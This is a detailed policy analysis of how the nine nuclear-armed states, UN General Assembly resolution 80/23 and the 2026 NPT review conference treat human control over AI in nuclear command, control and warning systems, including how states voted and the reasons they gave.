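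Beijing has meanwhile repeated the general principle. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's readout of the September talks included that phrase, but in reference to AI as a whole. Xi made a similar appeal when the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the same summit.

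The closest thing to a renewal came the next day from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons, but a nuclear strike is a major military action, so this understanding would cover one.

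The understanding between Trump and Xi covers more operations than the Lima affirmation, but its requirement is weaker because a human can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it. Bessent spoke of "military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence, which would give the machine the role that Biden and Xi had reserved for people. This was a spoken remark by a finance minister, so it may be unwise to read much into the phrasing. A week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

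The Lima affirmation thus seems to have lost prominence without either government renouncing it. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where each government could restore the original wording by adding one sentence to its readout.

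## What else have the nuclear-armed governments said?

The United States had made a broader promise before the Lima affirmation. In August 2022 it joined Britain and France in pledging "human control and involvement" in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. The pledge appeared in a joint working paper for that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is normally held every five years.

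Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now said something in favour of human control. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) quotes all seven and describes a "broad but loose consensus". The consensus is loose because some governments have said only that a person will decide on nuclear use, while others have also made promises about the warnings a leader receives or the crews who carry out the order. Most have disclosed very little about their plans to put AI into their nuclear systems.

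### The joint pledge of 2022

The words "informing" and "executing" extend the 2022 pledge beyond the final decision. Suppose a state's software sent a missile warning straight to its leader, with no officer checking it, and the leader then ordered a strike. The state could still claim to respect the Lima wording, because a person made the final decision. But it would have broken the 2022 pledge, because a report that an attack has begun is critical to informing that decision. A state would also break the pledge if its software received a valid order and fired the missiles without a crew.

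The three governments promised more than an American commission on AI and national security had recommended in 2021. The commission wanted the main nuclear powers to affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons", which covers only the decision itself. The three governments also promised both "control" and "involvement", so it would not be enough for a person to take part while a machine effectively decided. The word "sovereign" probably signals that each government will keep its own procedures and answer to nobody else for them.

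Planning is a harder case. Officers choose targets and draft strike options in peacetime, and a president in a hurry can pick only from what they have prepared. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, warned at the Castel Gandolfo assembly that AI's speed could weaken human oversight of the plans as well as of the key decisions. The association published his remarks as *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The pledge arguably covers planning, since the options inform the choice. But as the association points out, governments have no agreed definitions or guidelines for applying it, so each can judge for itself whether an officer's signature on a target list drafted by software is enough.

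The working paper has no legal force of its own, though other states have taken note of it. The preamble to UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), quotes the pledge but attributes it only to Britain and France. For the United States, it cites the Lima affirmation, which is narrower than the pledge Washington made in the working paper.

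### The United States

The Biden administration made the joint pledge national policy in October 2022. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use. The word "terminate", which is not in the joint text, extends the commitment to the end of a nuclear war, when a president might be trying to stop further strikes despite damaged communications.

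The Pentagon defined "in the loop" in 2012 for autonomous weapons, to mean that an operator must select and authorise the specific targets. That definition suits a missile crew but is hard to apply to a satellite or a radar, which does not attack anything, so the policy leaves open what an early-warning officer must do beyond receiving the machine's report.

The promise comes at the end of a paragraph about accidental and mistaken launches. In the same paragraph, the U.S. Department of Defense wrote that the country keeps the ability to launch while under attack but does not rely on it, and that in the "most plausible scenarios" there would be time for full deliberation. American policy on human control therefore rests partly on the assumption that a surprise attack leaving the president less than ten minutes is unlikely. The Pentagon declined to lower alert levels any further, arguing that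 this could give an adversary more reason to attack. It said it would commission an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of the weapons, NC3 and the warning systems, as Congress had directed.

Congress wrote its own version of the principle into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which became law on 23 December 2024. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* sets out the American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions. "Positive" means that a person has to do something to carry out the decision. A system that fired missiles unless an officer stopped it would violate that principle, even though a human was supervising.

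The statement is strong on execution but has no equivalent requirement for warning or advice. It uses the word "should", and the section creates no reporting duty or penalty. In the same section, Congress encouraged the use of AI where it saw opportunities to strengthen early-warning networks and strategic communications, speed up planning and model how stockpiled weapons would function, provided that the Pentagon took "particular care" not to expose critical systems. Legislators evidently thought early warning could be further automated while people stayed in charge of launches.

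The Trump administration has kept the policy in a shorter form. In its national report to the 2026 review conference, it promised to keep a human "in the loop" in every case for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The Arms Control Association dates the report to May, after the conference had opened. U.S. delegates told the conference they had held a voluntary side event to discuss the report.

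The new sentence omits the phrase "all actions critical to". That could widen the promise, because officials can no longer exempt an action by calling it non-critical. It could also loosen the promise, because the 2022 text required a person for every critical action, whereas one officer somewhere in the warning process might satisfy the 2026 text. The association treats the report as a reaffirmation, as the administration probably intended. If so, the difference is only in the drafting, but a future administration could still use it.

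Commanders of US Strategic Command have been enthusiastic about AI. In October 2024 its then head said that advanced AI provides "decision advantage" and could help integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities more effectively. In March 2026 the current commander, Richard Correll, described AI and machine learning as "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", where they help to analyse "vast data streams". Kimball quoted both remarks to the laureates. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that Correll also said the Pentagon must adopt AI for an advantage in decisions and in combat, and must coordinate autonomous systems with human control.

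None of this identifies a particular system. Strategic Command also has conventional missions, so AI could be integral to its work without playing any part in launch orders. But analysing data streams is a way of informing decisions, and this is the stage where the difference between the 2022 pledge and the Lima affirmation has practical consequences.

Changes in American strategy may increase the demand for such tools. Pentagon officials previewed a new Nuclear Strategy Review in August 2026, and Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary for policy, said they wanted to give the president "credible, rational nuclear options", according to the Arms Control Association (2026). Colby argued for limited strikes in proportion to America's stakes in a regional crisis. More options, each fitted to a particular crisis, would probably take more work to draft and compare, and Kimball's worry would then apply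 to more plans.

### Britain and France

In its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, two months before the joint pledge, Britain promised to ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", and it encouraged other nuclear powers to do the same. The promise covers control of the weapons themselves, not only the moment of decision. "Political" also suggests that authority must come from an elected leader rather than a general acting alone.

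Britain's existing arrangements show that political control "at all times" can evidently include control exercised in advance. Each prime minister writes sealed letters for the commanders of the missile submarines to open if an attack has destroyed the government. A commander who followed such a letter would be carrying out a politician's instructions, but the politician might have written them years earlier and would have known nothing about the attack. A government could try to defend a pre-programmed response on the same grounds, although the joint pledge would still require a person to execute it.

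The British strategy says little about where AI might be used. The government promised human control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which allows for such use without announcing a programme. Britain renewed the broader commitment in September 2024, when it endorsed the Seoul summit's Blueprint for Action.

France has relied on the joint text. Its national report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members recalled the 2022 pledge in a section on "Control over nuclear weapons and decision of use". France submitted the report in 2025, at a preparatory meeting for the 2026 conference, and Reaching Critical Will's *National reports submitted to the 2025 NPT Preparatory Committee* lists it as covering 2022 to 2026. France also endorsed the Seoul blueprint. It has therefore made promises about both the decision and the actions around it, in words it shares with its allies.

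The French statements in the Arms Control Association's list do not describe any plan to use AI in nuclear command. France has become more secretive about its nuclear forces. It recently decided to stop giving even an upper limit for the size of its arsenal, according to Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a newsletter on nuclear policy. This makes detailed disclosure about French command systems less likely, though it does not make the 2022 pledge less sincere.

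### China

China's only explicit promise about the decision to use nuclear weapons is the affirmation Xi made with Biden. A year later, in a broader white paper on arms control published in November 2025, the government wrote that people must take "the ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" must stay under human control, so that none acts without authorisation.

This sentence covers more weapons than the Lima affirmation, but it does not mention nuclear weapons, warning systems or communications, and the word "relevant" leaves Beijing to choose which weapons count. Responsibility also differs from decision, because a state can hold an officer responsible for a strike even if software made the choice. The stated purpose, preventing unauthorised actions, would cover a machine that fired without orders, but not obviously a leader who gave a valid order because a machine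 had falsely reported an attack.

China did not sign the Seoul blueprint, which would have closed some of these gaps. Its key sentence, as the Arms Control Association quotes it, is almost word for word the pledge that the three Western nuclear powers drafted in 2022, including the passage on "informing and executing". China may therefore have disliked who wrote the pledge as much as what it covered.

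Outsiders know even less about China's plans for AI. In a background paper in the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *E-newsletter* (2026), Lora Saalman of SIPRI found that China and India have released only limited official information on how their nuclear command systems are organised, whereas the United States has published a great deal. China had not submitted a national report to the 2026 review conference when *Messages from Moscow* appeared, shortly before the conference opened on 27 April.

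The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* nevertheless describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as "racing" to put AI into nuclear command. American commanders' own statements support at least part of that description. The evidence for China comes from outside analysts, such as those at SIPRI who have identified AI in Chinese radars and missile guidance. This difference in evidence may be due more to American openness than to any American lead.

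### Russia

For years, Russia discussed human control mainly to dispute the terms used to describe it. In comments on a UN resolution about military AI, which the Arms Control Association dates to December 2024, Russia called human control over weapons that use AI "an important constraint" and said that the person who decides to use force bears the responsibility. It also opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human control and judgement" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them.

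Russia then went further in its national report to the 2026 review conference. Citing its military doctrine and deterrence policy, it stated that the president decides on the use of nuclear weapons. It added that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in the nuclear field, under the strict oversight of the country's top military and political leaders. The government described this approach as "an absolute constant" in a time of technological change. Strategic Simplicity had not seen Russia make such a statement before and found it encouraging. Russia confirmed to the conference on 29 April that it had submitted the report.

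Russia's statement is clear enough about the decision but broad and vague about the wider system. "The field of nuclear weapons" could include everything from radars to warhead storage, yet Russia did not name any stage at which a person must act. A "decisive role" for people also leaves room for software to have a large role, as long as people make the final decision. The English versions differ on the leadership's role. The association's machine translation uses "strict oversight", while the newsletter uses "strict control", which would be a stronger promise.

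Russia was willing to describe its own forces in language close to what it had rejected for international agreements. This is consistent if it objects to letting others define the terms and measure it against them. Such an objection would also fit its argument, in the same report, that more transparency does not automatically reduce strategic risks and could even increase them. Russia also said it would not work on risk reduction within the group of five nuclear-weapon states under present conditions, though it will continue existing measures such as notifications and communication lines.

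Russia also addressed human control of a more traditional kind, insisting that control over the nuclear weapons it has deployed in Belarus remains centralised and "is not transferred to anyone". Its concern was compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids handing nuclear weapons to other states. According to the newsletter, statements by the Belarusian president have not always matched this account.

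The newsletter and the association quote no passage that describes a plan to use AI in nuclear command. The missile commander's remark that replacing people was "currently impractical" concerned only the launch decision. Perimeter shows that the Soviet government was ready to automate much of what comes before that decision.

### India and Pakistan

The Government of India's *Statement by India, High-Level Segment of the Conference on Disarmament* (2026) records that India made its statement on 24 February 2026 at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva. Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri said that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". The plural "decisions" makes this slightly wider than the Lima wording, since it also covers moving warheads to their missiles or raising the alert level, either of which could come well before any order to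 fire.

In *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, Nichole Ballawar (2026) argues that India's statement and resolution 80/23 both hold that human judgment must stay at the core of nuclear decisions. That describes the principle fairly, but the two differ in scope. The resolution demands human control over the command and communications systems themselves, while Misri promised it only for decisions. Software that sorted radar tracks for India's leaders would be covered by the resolution's demand but not by Misri's promise.

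Misri also said that India had developed a framework for judging whether AI in defence is trustworthy, based on reliability, safety and transparency, according to News On AIR (2026), the state broadcaster's news service. The framework might one day apply to nuclear command, but it does not show where India intends to use AI. Saalman's finding that official information is scarce applies here too.

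Pakistan is unusual in using the word "meaningful". In its reply to the UN resolution on military AI, it noted that some states had committed themselves to "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions". It said it supported the principle and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. The pledges by the United States, Britain, France and China quoted above do not contain that word, so Pakistan credited others with a stronger promise than they had made. Pakistan did not quite make that promise itself, since supporting a principle is weaker than undertaking to follow it.

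Pakistan has set itself a difficult standard if "meaningful" control requires time to think. After the Indian strike of May 2025, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister described a deadline of 30 to 45 seconds, which is too short for any leader to deliberate. A military that expected to face such a deadline again would have a strong reason to automate its warning system.

Pakistan made a second commitment by endorsing the Seoul blueprint. Its position therefore also covers the actions that inform and execute a decision, which makes it closer to Britain's and France's than to India's. The Arms Control Association's entry for Pakistan mentions no official plan to use AI in nuclear command.

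### Israel and North Korea

The association has no entry for Israel or North Korea. Either government may have spoken about this elsewhere, but neither has made a pledge that features in the debate, as the other seven states have.

Israel has made no public promise about the launch decision or the command system, and has published no official plan for AI in nuclear command. It has an obvious reason for silence, since a promise about who would decide to use its nuclear weapons would amount to confirming that it has them. Even a general statement in favour of human control over nuclear launches could prompt the question of why Israel was making it.

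North Korea's September 2022 law on nuclear forces policy gives the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, all decisive powers over nuclear weapons. It also provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. The law is not about AI, and "automatically" could mean that officers have standing orders to fire if the leadership comes under attack, rather than that a machine would launch the weapons. Standing orders would be the more natural arrangement for a country with limited early warning.

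On either interpretation, the law is hard to reconcile with other governments' promises. Kim would have made the decision before anyone knew the circumstances, and the people or machines carrying it out would only have to establish that an attack was threatening the command system. North Korea has not publicly explained how they would do that. It could adopt the Rome Declaration's rule about automated systems and still keep the law, as long as an officer gave the final order.

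### The nine positions side by side

The table gives the most recent statement for each state in the Arms Control Association's list, with North Korea's law added.

| State | Latest statement | Scope | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | May 2026: a human "in the loop" in all cases | The president's decision, and informing and executing it | National report to a treaty conference |
| Britain | September 2024: endorsed the Seoul blueprint | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions | Non-binding summit document |
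| France | 2025: recalled the 2022 pledge | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions | National report to treaty members |
| China | November 2025: people take "ultimate responsibility" | "Relevant" weapons systems; nuclear decision covered only in Lima | Government white paper |
| Russia | Spring 2026: people play a "decisive role" | The president's decision, and the nuclear field in general | National report to a treaty conference |
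| India | February 2026: human control will remain | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Speech at a negotiating forum |
| Pakistan | After December 2024: supports "meaningful human control" | Decisions on use; wider through the Seoul blueprint | Written reply to the UN |
| Israel | None listed | None | None |
| North Korea | September 2022: the leader decides, with "automatic" retaliation | Decision on use; AI not addressed | Domestic law |

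## What did the UN General Assembly demand, and how did states vote?

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons, whether or not those systems use AI. Resolution 80/23 passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it, although seven have endorsed human control in some form. Few of those seven states' reasons for not supporting the resolution concerned the principle of human control.

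### From Mexico's draft to the Assembly

Mexico began consulting other governments in July 2025. It submitted the draft in October together with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. Ten more states later co-sponsored it: Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Equatorial Guinea, Honduras, Indonesia and Ireland. None of the sixteen has nuclear weapons or belongs to NATO.

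The draft went first to the First Committee, where all UN members debate disarmament and security before the Assembly votes. Mexico's delegate presented it there on 30 October and stressed that it would cost the UN nothing and create no new mechanism or process, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Mexico had also softened the text. Egypt voted for it but regretted that the drafters had given up "a considerable portion" of their ambition without winning the nuclear-weapon states' support. Japan praised the revisions but abstained.

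The committee adopted the draft on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. That date comes from the official record, the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* instead gives 6 November for both this vote and the vote on a broader text about military AI. The committee was still voting on other drafts on 6 November, so that date may belong to the broader text. NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025) is dated 1 November, probably because the meeting opened at 3 p.m. in New York, when it was already the next morning in Japan.

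When the full Assembly voted a month later, the resolution received three more votes in favour and one more against, from the Central African Republic. Twenty-two of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

### What the Assembly asked for

In the preamble to resolution 80/23, which gives the reasons for the resolution, the General Assembly expressed concern that AI could reduce human control, distort the setting in which leaders make decisions and shorten the time they have to respond, especially at the moment of launch. It also listed technical weaknesses, including malfunction, outside intrusion, bias and "hallucinations", which are false outputs that some AI systems present as fact. It warned that these problems could lead to the accidental, unintended or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

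The drafters oddly described automation bias as something that affects "training data and algorithmic design". The term normally refers to people's tendency to trust a machine's output too much. A government that took the wording literally might check its software for this bias but not its officers.

The preamble also mentions benefits of AI, but only for disarmament, where it might help verify that states have dismantled their weapons. It does not mention better early warning or more secure communications, the uses that attract military commanders. Several governments later complained about these omissions.

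In paragraph 1 of the resolution, the UN General Assembly "demands" that human control and oversight be maintained over nuclear command, control and communications systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. This is strong wording, since the Assembly can only recommend. The demand covers systems "including those that integrate" AI, so it also applies to those without AI, such as the older, rule-based Soviet Perimeter. It is not limited to particular countries, so it applies to Israel and North Korea as much as to the five nuclear-weapon states.

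The paragraph is much less exact about what a human has to do. The Assembly did not define "control" or "oversight", and it did not require that anyone have enough time or information to overrule the machine. A crew that watches an automatic system and can switch it off is arguably exercising oversight, but whether it is also in control depends on how quickly the system acts.

In paragraph 2, the General Assembly asked "those nuclear-weapon States that have not yet done so" to adopt and publish policies on AI in their command systems. The policies should affirm that these systems will stay under human control and "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. They should also put this principle into practice, presumably through rules and procedures. The Assembly also asked governments to tell relevant forums what they had done, but only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national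 security", so a government could publish a policy without revealing anything about how it works.

Two terms in this paragraph are open to dispute. "Nuclear-weapon States" normally means only the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. India, which has never joined the treaty, told the same committee through its delegate that it was "a responsible nuclear weapons state". The word "initiate" is ambiguous because a machine can start a decision without making it. For instance, an automatic alert from the American warning system can lead to a presidential decision within minutes. Most readers would probably take the phrase to mean only that a machine must not order a strike by itself.

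In paragraph 3 the Assembly stressed the urgent need for "common understandings" and confidence-building measures, and left the work to existing disarmament bodies and treaty meetings. It did not call for a treaty, although the phrase "other appropriate measures" could include one. Paragraph 4 put the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's next annual session, which opened in September 2026.

### The votes

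The First Committee voted separately on two paragraphs before it voted on the whole draft. It kept the preamble's paragraph on AI's technical weaknesses by 94 votes to 8, with 47 abstentions, and paragraph 4, on the next session's agenda, by 101 to 7, with 43 abstentions. The table shows how each nuclear-armed state voted in the committee, according to the official record. The last column shows which of them were among the nine opponents in the full Assembly, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

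| State | Technical weaknesses | Next session's agenda | Whole text in committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| Britain | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| France | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| Israel | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| North Korea | Abstained | Abstained | Against | Against |
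| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Not among the opponents |
| India | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Not among the opponents |
| Pakistan | In favour | Abstained | Abstained | Not among the opponents |

Mennesson and Harjani report that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan presumably abstained again in December. The resolution's other opponents in the full Assembly were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. Pakistan's delegate told the committee that Pakistan had voted for paragraph 4, but the official record lists an abstention.

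Most of America's allies abstained in the committee, including Japan, South Korea and all 29 NATO members without nuclear weapons of their own. The only European Union members in favour were the four outside NATO: Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta. Belarus, which hosts Russian nuclear weapons, also abstained, although Russia had urged other states to vote against the text.

But the allies did not all vote the same way. Australia, which relies on American nuclear protection, supported the resolution. Japan, Canada and Belgium abstained on the text as a whole but voted for paragraph 4, so they wanted the discussion to continue even though they could not endorse this version. Mexico could try to win them over with a revised text.

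### Why the opponents said no

Delegates explained their votes on 30 and 31 October and on 3 November. The UN's transcripts of these meetings are machine-generated, so quotations from them may contain small errors.

The French delegate, speaking for France, Britain and the United States, gave one reason for opposing the draft: it "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI (United Nations, *First Committee, 22nd plenary meeting*, 2025). The delegate then repeated the three countries' pledge to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Trump administration thus renewed the full 2022 wording some months before giving the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference a shorter version.

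The complaint about benefits is fair, because the preamble treats them so narrowly, but it does not fully explain a vote against. Of the states that made much the same complaint, Japan and India abstained, and Australia and Switzerland voted in favour. France, Britain and the United States also opposed paragraph 4, which has nothing to do with the merits of AI. Their opposition to it suggests that they objected both to the wording and to the Assembly taking up the subject every year.

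On 3 November, the American delegate gave a further reason that was not specific to this resolution. The United States wanted the committee to take up its annual nuclear texts only every two or three years, to avoid repeating "the same contentious votes". This might explain the American vote on the agenda, but if the United States had only wanted fewer meetings, it could have abstained on the rest.

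The three governments may also have disliked the scope of paragraph 1, though none of them gave this as a reason. Their own pledge covers actions they judge critical, whereas the Assembly demanded control over entire systems. Accepting that demand would have meant giving up the right to decide which actions are critical.

Russia objected more broadly. Its delegate called it "counterproductive" to separate AI in nuclear systems from the wider strategic balance, and said talks on the issue should take place mainly among states with nuclear weapons. The delegate also called the draft premature because governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means. Russia argued that without agreed definitions, any commitment would be speculative and open to different interpretations.

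Russia's objection about definitions is sound against paragraph 1, in which the Assembly demanded something it had not defined. It is much weaker against paragraph 3, in which the Assembly asked states to develop the common understandings that Russia said were missing. Russia's preference for talks among nuclear-armed states is also hard to reconcile with its later refusal, in its 2026 report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, to work on risk reduction within the group of five nuclear-weapon states under present conditions. If the Assembly is also the wrong forum, it is unclear where Russia would be willing to discuss the subject.

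Israel explained its votes on several other texts on 30 October and 3 November but did not mention this one. North Korea's statement on 30 October also dealt with other drafts. North Korea abstained on both paragraphs put to separate votes, then voted against the whole text, so it probably objected to something else in it. Paragraph 1 is a plausible candidate, given North Korea's law on automatic nuclear retaliation, but this is a guess based on how it voted.

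### Why China, India and Pakistan abstained

China's delegate found "commendable elements" in the draft and said that China favours a people-centred approach to military AI. But China thought some paragraphs put too much weight on the risks and touched on "sensitive issues" such as nuclear command systems without addressing the legitimate concerns of nuclear-weapon states. The objection about sensitive issues is difficult to meet because nuclear command systems are the subject of the resolution.

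China was also wary of transparency. The day before, explaining its vote on a different resolution, it had said that countries should take transparency measures voluntarily and according to their own conditions. Paragraph 2 comes close to that position, since the Assembly asked for voluntary reports and made an exception for national security. But China has published very little about its nuclear command, and a published policy would give other governments a standard for judging its conduct.

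India told the committee that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Its foreign secretary made a similar promise in Geneva more than three months later. India abstained because it considered AI in nuclear command "a very complex subject" on which states lacked common concepts. It also argued that AI might improve these systems and that governments should not stigmatise a whole technology. The resolution does not prohibit AI in nuclear command, but its preamble lists only the dangers of using AI there, which could reasonably give the impression that it does.

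Pakistan abstained partly because it considered the resolution too narrow. Its delegate agreed that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons but argued that the dangers extend beyond command systems. In regions with nuclear weapons, the delegate said, fully autonomous weapons and AI tools that advise commanders could also cause a conflict to escalate. Pakistan did not name India, but the argument fits the situation between the two countries, since a drone or targeting program used in a conventional battle could bring them closer to nuclear war without affecting either side's launch system.

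Pakistan also objected that nuclear-armed states have different practices for publishing information about their command systems. It therefore wanted a resolution that covered more kinds of AI but allowed more secrecy. Covering enough kinds of AI to satisfy Pakistan might alarm other nuclear-armed states even more.

### What supporters thought they were voting for

Supporters interpreted the resolution in different ways. Australia said the resolution sent "an important demand signal" about human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The text is broader than that and covers whole systems. Iran praised the resolution for stressing "meaningful human control", although the word "meaningful" does not appear in it. Zimbabwe took it as a demand for "total and uncompromised human control", a standard that today's partly automated warning systems might not meet.

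These differences partly support Russia's warning about varied interpretations. The 118 states that voted for the resolution do not necessarily share a single definition of human control. The resolution may still be useful, since states often agree on a principle before they agree on its details.

Switzerland gave the most detailed criticism of any supporter. Its delegate said the drafters had not considered what is specific to human control in the nuclear field and had not explained concretely how the follow-up work should proceed. Switzerland abstained on the paragraph about technical weaknesses because malfunction and intrusion are problems of digital systems in general, not of AI in particular. It also thought the wording might overstate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident, when in practice the error would usually have to mislead a person first.

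Egypt and Zimbabwe objected to the phrase "possible risks" in the title, saying the risks were real. Egypt also wanted states to look at AI across the "entire lifecycle" of nuclear weapons, which would include their design and maintenance as well as command.

Zimbabwe added that its vote was not "a license" for anyone to use nuclear weapons. States that want to abolish the weapons did not want to appear to accept them provided a human controlled their use, so three of the four operative paragraphs include the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons".

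### Did the resolution change anything?

In the months after the vote, several states that had withheld support did something close to what was requested in paragraph 2. India made its promise at the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026, and Russia and the United States described their policies in reports to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference that spring. The resolution deserves little credit for this, because treaty members were submitting national reports to that conference anyway, and the United States and India had both stated their positions before the Assembly voted. Russia's statement is the most interesting because it was new and Russia had called the whole discussion premature.

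None of these statements fully met the request. The three governments affirmed that humans would stay in charge, but published no rules that would let an outsider judge how this works in a warning centre or missile crew.

Mennesson and Harjani nevertheless see the resolution as a key platform for further talks on the human role in nuclear command. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) is more reserved, describing it as a cautious step still limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The voting record supports the more reserved view, because five of the nine nuclear-armed states opposed putting the subject on the agenda, which limits the resolution's use as a platform for talks.

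### The broader resolutions on military AI

The Assembly has addressed military AI more broadly in separate resolutions. It adopted resolution 79/239 in December 2024, with American support, and resolution 80/58, which arranged informal exchanges among states in Geneva, on 1 December 2025. The 2025 text passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. This time the United States voted against it, as did Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi, so American and Russian resistance in 2025 went beyond nuclear command. Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan neither opposed the broader text nor abstained. Their difficulty with resolution 80/23 therefore seems to have been its nuclear subject, not a general reluctance to discuss military AI at the UN.

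### Back on the agenda in 2026

Paragraph 4 put the subject back on the Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026. States can propose a new resolution under an agenda item but do not have to. It is unclear whether Mexico or any other state proposed one and, if so, how states voted.

The First Committee adopted Japan's annual resolution on nuclear disarmament on 27 October, and the General Assembly was due to vote on it in early December (春夏冬, 2026, *日本の核廃絶決議案、国連第一委で150か国の賛成で採択 中ロなど7か国が反対*). Any new text on AI in nuclear command would probably have followed a similar timetable. On 4 December, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (95.5 WSB, 2026) reported a similar demand for human control from the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.

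On any new resolution, the votes of Japan, Canada and Belgium would be a good test of whether Mexico had answered the complaint about AI's benefits. A changed vote by any nuclear-armed state would matter more. Pakistan and India seem most likely to switch, since both told the committee that only humans should decide on nuclear use and asked for changes that a redraft could at least partly make.

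## What have treaty conferences and military AI summits said?

The draft final document of the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty called for human control of nuclear weapons until the day before the conference ended, when its president removed the call after Russia objected. The conference then failed to agree on any final document. In December the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons made a similar call, but no nuclear-armed state took part. Summits on military AI went further in 2024, when four nuclear-armed states joined dozens of states without nuclear weapons in endorsing a broad promise about nuclear weapons.

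### The Non-Proliferation Treaty conference

The conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May. It works by consensus, so any of the treaty's 191 parties can block a final document, but one that is adopted has the agreement of all five nuclear-weapon states. Four of those five had voted against resolution 80/23 less than six months earlier. An agreement would not have covered India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, or North Korea, which says it has left.

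Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese ambassador who presided over the 11th NPT Review Conference, circulated a "zero draft" on 6 May that called for effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026). Many delegations supported this. Several asked him to add that decisions to use nuclear weapons must stay under human control, and several thought the draft did too little about AI in nuclear command. His 13 May revision named AI among the technologies of concern, as the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* reports.

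*NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document* (2026), an unsigned and unverified comparison posted online, gives the fullest wording of the first two revisions. Some of its phrases match the Arms Control Association's reports and Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026), an analysis written the day before the conference closed. The table marks the parts that have no source but the comparison.

| Version | Human control | AI and other new technologies |
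|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 6 May | Over nuclear weapons, at all times | Reduce risks such as interference with command systems |
| First revision, 13 May | Over "decisions to employ nuclear weapons" (unverified) | Reduce risks, "in particular" from AI |
| Second revision, around 17 May | "Full and effective" at all times; again over decisions (unverified) | Reduce risks from AI; use new technologies to help disarmament (unverified) |
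| Third revision, 21 May | None | Discuss "risks and benefits" |
| Fourth revision, 22 May | None | Discuss risks and benefits |

If the unverified wording is right, Viet responded to the request about decisions by applying the promise to the decision to use nuclear weapons instead of to the weapons themselves. This made the promise clearer but narrower. The United States, Britain and France would have taken on no new commitment, because their 2022 promise also covered the actions that inform and execute the decision. But Russia and China had never accepted such a sentence in a document agreed with the treaty's other members.

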